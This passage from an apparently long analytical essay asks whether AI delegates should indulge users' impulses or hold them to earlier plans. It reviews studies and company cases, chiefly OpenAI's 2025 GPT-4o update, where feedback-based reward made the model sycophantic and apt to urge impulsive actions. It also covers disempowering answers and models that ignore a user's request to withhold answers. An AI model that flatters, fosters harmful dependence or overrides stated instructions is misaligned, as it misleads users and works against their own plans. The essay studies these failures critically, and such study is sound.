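The paper defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when an AI could distort a user's beliefs, or when the user hands it moral judgments or decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

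Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model filtered out irrelevant ones. For example, asking the AI whether one is a good person counted as moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance counted as severe. When checked against human ratings, over 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level.

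Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers assessed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude drafted. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

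| What the AI could affect | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users tended to approve of potentially disempowering conversations, but less so once they appeared to have acted on the AI's advice or judgments. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them were the exception, presumably because most still held those beliefs. They had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and few expressed regret.

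The drop in approval is weaker evidence than it seems that users changed their minds. The researchers often identified harm by the user's regret, such as when someone wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. A person who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs up, so the low ratings partly follow from how the researchers selected the cases. Users who were happy with the messages they sent would not have counted. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

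*Who's in Charge?* also suggests that approval may be high because people have a robust desire to defer. On this reading, people who ask an AI what to text a partner are getting what they want and would still want it on reflection. The paper adds that adults sometimes willingly hand authority to others, and that deferring is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that conflict with the person's values.

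Ratings can't distinguish a lasting wish to defer to an AI from an impulse. One person might decide on Sunday to let an AI write their difficult messages, then use it on Tuesday as planned. Another might plan to write their own and give in. Both could leave a thumbs up. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted before the conversation, and again some weeks later.

Developers commonly train AI models using a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested whether one such model would give disempowering answers higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially increase or decrease the share of disempowering answers. The preference model had been trained to reward honesty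 and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. This may explain why its scores did not reflect users' approval of disempowering answers more strongly, though they did not counteract that approval either.

### Asking people what they value

A company that distrusts ratings can ask users what they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well people's stated wishes match what they reward with high ratings, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important it was to them that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then put questions to up to four models at a time and rated 29,347 answers in total from 1 to 100.

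Features the survey did not cover affected the ratings at least as much as those it covered. Answers one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points, and answers with one standard deviation more refusals or disclaimers received 2.1 fewer. Users might therefore also give lower ratings to patient delegates, which sometimes have to refuse, although the refusals in these answers did not enforce anything the user had asked for.

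People who gave a quality high priority gave better ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality, but they did not clearly reward answers that scored higher on an automatic measure of it. Part of the gap between what people say they want and what they reward may therefore come from poor measurement. For instance, Chen and colleagues measured how informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalized words, and this count was only weakly related to whether readers found the answer informative.

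People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when rating later ones, but their general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave it. This suggests it is better to ask the student for a specific rule, such as no food orders before nine on weekdays, than to ask how much they value discipline.

Chen and colleagues found that personal information did little to help predict which of two answers someone would prefer. A simple model of general preferences was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they liked long answers, but most had only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes. A delegate with months of a user's history might predict that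 user's preferences better.

### Instructions or past choices

In the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an agent given 13 of a person's past choices correctly predicted 74 percent of 13 later ones, and an agent given the person's written prompt predicted 71 percent. Two well-selected past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy. Both kinds of information helped only moderately, since an agent with no information about the person predicted 65 percent.

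The participants' prompts did worse mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a prompt from a participant's 13 choices, an agent using it was right 73 percent of the time. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long as the participants'. So a delegate could help the student by drafting a rule for them to approve, though it would have to base the rule on what the student wants and not on the Tuesdays they skipped.

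Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. When one agent was more accurate, only 56 percent chose it, which is not clearly better than guessing. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. People's choice of delegate, even with money at stake, may therefore be better evidence of what they expect than of which delegate serves them better.

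These results favor learning from behavior only if a delegate's job is to do what the person would have done. That standard is reasonable for lotteries, but the delegate that best predicted what the student does on Tuesdays would expect the student to skip and would order the food. The paper leaves present bias to future research and notes that present bias can make a person's true preferences unclear.

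It did test what agents do when a prompt and past choices point to different lotteries. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the prompt 67 percent of the time, and one based on GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difference suggests that two students with the same instruction and history could get quite different delegates, even if no student or developer chose how patient the delegate should be.

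### Recommending what people wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) came closer to comparing patient and indulgent assistants directly. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The first was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal, and the second an article with personal finance tips.

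In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then received an article recommendation, either from one of the two recommenders or picked at random. They could choose the recommended article or have one picked at random from a set of ten. Whatever they chose, they had to read the recommended article and give their reactions. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed. Ratings are on seven-point scales.

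| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19 percent more per month for the recommender based on ideal preferences. This supports the view that people value being guided toward what they wish they wanted, even when they enjoy it less. A company that sold subscriptions might therefore choose the ideal-preference recommender, though one that counted clicks would choose the other.

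The commercial evidence is the weakest, though. No participants paid for the service or came back to it, and the difference in their willingness to use it again was only 0.18 points. On a real platform, the 60 percent who turned down the article that matched their ideals would not have read it, so they could not have felt better off from reading it. Some participants may also have thought they ought to appreciate an article on personal finance.

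In laboratory choices between chatbots, by contrast, people tended to prefer the one that was more pleasant at the time. The difference may arise partly because recommending a worthy article doesn't contradict anyone. Timing alone can't explain the difference. Khambatta and colleagues asked about future use after people had finished reading, when the temptation of the other article had passed, but the chatbot experiments also asked after the conversation.

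A recommender also leaves the reader free to ignore its suggestion. A delegate would be similar if it recommended studying on Tuesday but still ordered the food when the student insisted. These results suggest that people may welcome such a delegate, but not that they would accept one that refused to order it.

### What happens when people stop

If daily use of an assistant means that people benefit from it, the ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment should have been worse off than those who gave it up for one day.

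People who took a break from AI showed no detectable change in emotional state or general psychological well-being compared with the control group. They spent about as much time working and were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, so long-term use did not indicate that someone would benefit less from a break.

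But the experiment recorded how long people worked, not how much they got done, and getting more done may be the main benefit of AI for most of them. It also admitted only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Those who joined may have valued it too, since they were paid to give it up. More people also dropped out of the control group than the two-week group (26 percent versus 14 percent), which could have affected the comparison even though the researchers adjusted for it.

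People who had stopped using AI for two weeks later reported spending less time on it than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Those who had stopped may have overestimated how much they had cut back, or the sample may have been too small to show a real change.

These results don't show that the participants were breaking their own plans every day. A user who asks an AI for a recipe instead of calling a parent may have had no plan to talk to anyone, so a delegate that sides with long-run plans would have nothing to enforce. It could help only if the user learned about the effect and then decided to call more often.

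Continued use is just as hard to interpret when the product restrains people. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) followed users of a tool that limits online distractions and lets them choose how strict it is. They started with stricter settings and moved to easier ones, and over half ended up keeping the tool installed with all its restrictions off. Most still wanted it to keep offering the choice, seemingly because they expected to return to stricter settings soon. A company counting installations would overestimate how much restraint these users accepted, but if it counted only active restrictions, it would miss that many of them apparently still wanted to be restrained.

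## What companies have built and rewarded

If markets favor indulgent assistants, companies would likely follow their usage data even when their own staff have doubts. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and rolled it back within days. The update's main fault was sycophancy, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists "urging impulsive actions," which is closer to indulgence.

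### How GPT-4o became more flattering

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

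A made-up example shows how a change in weighting can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, training favors the flattering answer when

6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 5w, which means that w must exceed one third.

At a weight of 20 percent, the frank answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody decided that flattery was good.

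OpenAI then tested candidate versions on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, and report that a version known as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

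According to three employees, that team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy. In its milder account, OpenAI acknowledges that some testers found the model's behavior slightly off but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the favorable user data outweighed these concerns.

HH therefore did well even on return visits, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' model are better evidence of value than long visits. Its users may not have foreseen how the flattery would affect them, or most may simply have liked it. OpenAI could not tell which from its tests.

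The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. Some immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the model said the idea had potential. OpenAI decided by Sunday to withdraw the update and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later said it would block future launches over concerns about behavior even if user tests looked good.

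Supporters of the pessimistic view can point out that OpenAI released the sycophantic version because users rewarded it. Their opponents can reply that users also forced its withdrawal, much faster than any regulator could have. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have had different tastes from the people in the tests. OpenAI also acted too quickly for anyone to learn whether dissatisfied users would have left. Public embarrassment was enough to make OpenAI change the product, but that doesn't mean losing customers would have been enough.

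The correction was also partial. The restored version dated from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI stayed with the March version to keep its improvements in math, science and coding, so users who wanted those improvements also had to accept the flattery.

### The users who wanted it back

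In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Users complained that the new model was cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had removed the older models without notice. Within days, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users and watch how much they used it (Willison, 2025).

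In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This supports the pessimistic view's claim that competition makes restraint harder to sustain, although a company can also gain daily users by making its product more useful.

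OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

That percentage is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI did not say whether it was a share of daily, weekly or paying users. If it was a share of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, it would be 800,000 people. Only paying users could select GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the choice was higher. The newer models had also become the default, and many people never change a default.

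The decline also doesn't show that people stopped wanting what GPT-4o gave them. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm and choose styles such as "friendly". Some of GPT-4o's users may have left because they could get a similar manner elsewhere. Others had wanted it for creative work, so they weren't necessarily loyal to it because it agreed with them.

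The new settings fit the view that users should decide for themselves. They also let someone choose a candid assistant before a conversation in which they will want praise, much as the student gives an instruction on Sunday. This is at most a soft commitment, since users can change the setting at any time. OpenAI could learn something about demand for restraint by checking how often people choose candor in advance and then switch to a friendlier style during a difficult conversation.

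### A plan to "make people addicted"

404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* describes a 2026 internal plan for Scout, an agent for Microsoft's office software that can act on a user's behalf. The plan had three phases, taking Scout from "addictive app to agentic platform". In the first, which was to "make people addicted", Microsoft would enlarge the user base and add skills and tools that people would come to depend on daily.

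Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that making addictive AI was "absolutely a non goal" and that he didn't know who had written the document. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* reported that the document listed two Microsoft executives as its authors, including Omar Shahine, the corporate vice president in charge of Scout. According to the document, AI had helped write it and a human had checked every sentence. A Microsoft spokesperson said that Scout was meant to give people more time back, not increase their screen time.

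The document is good evidence that the people running the project wanted users to depend on it daily, but poor evidence that they wanted to exploit users' lapses. People depend daily on email and calendars without necessarily regretting it, and product managers sometimes use "addictive" to mean very popular. An agent that reliably enforced its user's study plan could also become part of daily life. Determining whether Scout is indulgent would require seeing what it does when a user's request conflicts with an earlier instruction.

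Dependence still matters because it makes switching to another delegate harder. That can help a patient delegate keep its user to a long-run plan, but it equally helps one that indulges short-term wants keep a user who has come to regret relying on it.

### What different sources of income reward

Companies now offer personal agents that carry out tasks for users. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. Meta's Muse does similar work and is free for most people. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people in the United States and Canada set up more than 10 million Muse agents in its first six weeks.

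The two companies earn money from these agents in different ways, so they have different reasons to welcome or prevent a lapse. The table shows how four sources of income affect those reasons in the case of the student who asks for food and a series.

| Source of income | Example | What increases it | What happens to it if the delegate prevents the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT | More views and clicks | Fewer chances to show an ad |
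| Fee per sale | Muse | More completed purchases | No fee from dinner |
| Flat subscription | Dots | More subscribers who stay | No direct loss, and perhaps lower computing costs, but an annoyed user may cancel |
| Payment by use | OpenAI's services for developers | More computing per customer | Depends on whether refusing takes less computing than ordering |

Muse comes closest to the indulgent company in the earlier model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that shopping is Muse's most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. He also said businesses will pay Meta a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, quotes him as saying that Meta would start making money from Muse sooner than it usually does with new products, partly because of its high computing costs.

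Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps bring in several hundred dollars a year for each American user and that he expects Muse to bring in more. With a hypothetical 5 percent fee, Meta would earn $10 from a $200 purchase, so two such purchases a month would bring in as much as a $20 monthly subscription. Meta would earn no fee if a delegate persuaded its user to wait a week and then not buy.

This doesn't mean that Muse encourages impulsive spending. Purchases of that size may include flights and other things people had planned to buy, and returns and complaints could make shoppers and sellers trust Meta less. But Meta collects the same fee on a completed sale whether it was planned or impulsive, so it would need some other reason to build a delegate that tells them apart.

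Under a flat subscription, each task costs OpenAI money and brings in no extra income, so a subscriber who asks for fewer pointless things is more profitable, provided they keep paying. Dots use so much computing that OpenAI at first offered them only to its highest-paying customers. It has since cut the cost, partly by sending tasks to cheaper models. One of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

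OpenAI measures its agents with LifeVal, a test that includes ordering groceries, booking classes and unsubscribing from email lists. Agents do well on such tasks by finishing what the user asked for, not by prolonging a conversation. But an agent can complete a grocery order perfectly even when the user had planned not to buy what is in it. It can also remove a temptation for good by unsubscribing the user from a shop's emails, so skill at finishing tasks can serve either a user's immediate wants or their long-run plans.

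Advertising gives OpenAI a second, growing source of income with different incentives. OpenAI charges advertisers by views or valid clicks, according to its help pages. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. These rates project recent income over a full year, so holiday sales inflate them.

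Even $3 billion a year from ads would be less than $3 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI would lose far more by driving away one subscriber than by showing a free user fewer ads. Judging by Meta's income per American user, the incentive to show ads could become much larger.

OpenAI has promised not to act on that incentive. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads don't influence answers and that the company doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The second promise still allows OpenAI to try to increase daily users, the goal in the October memo, because people can open an assistant often but briefly, as most would to order dinner.

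Anthropic decided not to put ads in Claude. It argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would reward getting users to spend more time and return more often, whereas the most useful conversation might be a short one. For example, if a user had trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one supported by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic makes money from subscriptions and business contracts, and says it would be open about its reasons if it ever reconsidered.

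Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude ad-free was also marketing. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) describes an accompanying commercial that mocked rivals for putting ads in chatbots. Anthropic evidently expected some people to choose an assistant because of its incentives, which requires them to think ahead about how an assistant might influence them. But avoiding ads is very different from refusing a user's request, and a subscription company can still lose customers by holding them to plans they made earlier.

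### Rules and training against flattery

Companies have also written down how they want their models to treat people. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update. This guidance did not prevent the update's release, because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass. It has since added one. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

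Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, asks Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts forms of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This standard tends to favor the student's long-run plan, because the student is in a better position to reflect on Sunday than on Tuesday. But the constitution also asks Claude to respect people's autonomy, and it leaves Claude to judge what someone would endorse. An explicit instruction given on Sunday would make that judgment easier, but it wouldn't settle whether Claude should refuse to order dinner.

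Anthropic has tested whether it can train its models to be less sycophantic. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. It counted some encouragement of impulses as sycophancy, such as telling a user that an expensive purchase is a great investment in themselves.

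Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 percent of those in which the user did not. Pushback was most common in conversations about relationships. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations that imitated this pushback, had the model produce two answers to each, and used another copy of Claude to judge which answer better followed Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

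For the comparison, researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the previous answers were their own. This was a demanding test of whether a model could change course after a bad start. But if some of those conversations came from Opus 4.6, choosing its failures would have made it look worse than usual. Other changes between the models could also explain the improvement, and Anthropic does not say how much the new training data contributed.

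Anthropic collected the test conversations through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and used the feedback to find answers that needed correcting. OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback in 2025 to reward answers people liked.

The results matter for patient delegates because such delegates should expect users to object when it is time to follow the plan. A model that gives way whenever a user objects could not hold anyone to a plan. Training can apparently make models firmer, so the remaining question is whether companies want firmer models. Testing the pessimistic view would require knowing whether people used the less sycophantic models more or less often, which Anthropic did not report.

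### Features that restrain, if users turn them on

Several companies now offer mild forms of restraint. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions. Its study mode, introduced in July 2025, guides students with questions and hints instead of giving the answer at once, and Anthropic and Google offer similar modes. In July 2026, Anthropic added a tool for people to reflect on how they use Claude.

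Study mode is the closest of these to a patient delegate. A student who intends to learn can turn it on before starting an assignment, which makes a quick answer less likely. But the student can also turn it off in the middle of a problem. It would have suited the people in the Python course who wanted a tool that asked questions before giving them code, but it would have been less help to those who abandoned their own rules under pressure.

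The reflection tool instead gives people feedback on their own behavior. In the earlier experiments, such feedback made people more eager to finalize a decision in advance but more wary of contracts with a penalty. A company that shows users this record but gives them no way to act on it would make no use of their greater willingness to decide in advance.

No known figures show how many people use these features regularly or how many stop when a reminder appears, so the features are good evidence of what companies are willing to build but weak evidence of what users want. They fit the market model's prediction that companies will offer patience as an optional extra. The test would be whether a company makes study mode hard to leave for students who ask for that.

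Social media companies have more experience with how restraint affects their business. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. That is bad for a company whose revenue depends on time spent, but it doesn't show that the users were worse off.

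A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it removes useful ranking along with the pull of engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed evidence from platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* and found that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but that platforms could retain even more of them by also considering the quality of posts and asking users which ones they wanted to see. In this respect, what users say they want conflicts less with what keeps them on a platform than the pessimistic view suggests.

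The same review found that few people use controls that let them adjust their own feeds. If AI assistants are similar, a company that offers a setting favoring users' long-run plans may conclude that nobody wants it because few turn it on, even though users might stay if it were the default. Results from feeds would not fully apply to a delegate that refuses requests, because a better-ranked feed still gives its user something to enjoy.

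### How models behaved in 2025

Company policies can be compared with the behavior of 20 models in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of how far models support people's ability to shape their own future. Language models wrote 500 test messages for each of six kinds of behavior, and OpenAI's o3 graded the answers by deducting points for specific faults. All these models are now several generations old.

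| Behavior | What the test looked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim the user didn't ask about | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or personal adviser | 37.2% |
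| Defer important decisions | Declines to make a major life decision for the user | 38.7% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects the user's unusual values | 41.6% |

The tests of learning come closest to a conflict between plan and impulse. The user asks for help with a problem but, as a small act of self-restraint, also asks the model not to state the answer. Models typically explained the method step by step and then gave the answer anyway, even though the user had asked them not to in the same message. An instruction that the user gave two days earlier and has since contradicted would be even harder to follow.

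This may be due more to carelessness than to commercial pressure. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that models answered questions even when asked not to because developers had trained them to answer. The scores for learning are also among the least certain, because o3 and human graders agreed less on them than on any other behavior.

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 23.3 percent compared with 56.2 percent for Meta's. In these tests, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than money, and a model lost points for steering them back toward money. A company can therefore train models that are comparatively good at encouraging independence but still impose a conventional idea of what people should want. A patient delegate with that habit might enforce a plan to save money but question a plan to spend a year painting.

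The benchmark doesn't measure what users would choose. In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the model to decide, and the model scores well by declining. Someone who shares Sugden's view might see declining as disrespecting the user's choice. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people could prefer assistants with lower scores, for instance because they would rather get an answer immediately than clarify a question.

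### Laws on companions and addictive design

Lawmakers have paid more attention to companion chatbots than to delegates that run errands. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to remind users every three hours to take a break, but only users they know are minors.

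An earlier draft of the California law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. They kept a weaker measure, a reminder that users can ignore and that appears long after most people would have decided whether to study.

Other proposals would restrict companies more. The GUARD Act, which American senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 that would address addictive design in consumer products generally. If such a law targets features that prolong use, it could constrain a chatbot designed to keep users from ending a conversation. It would do little about an agent that earns a fee on each sale, because a sale, such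 as a tired student's dinner order, can take only a few seconds.
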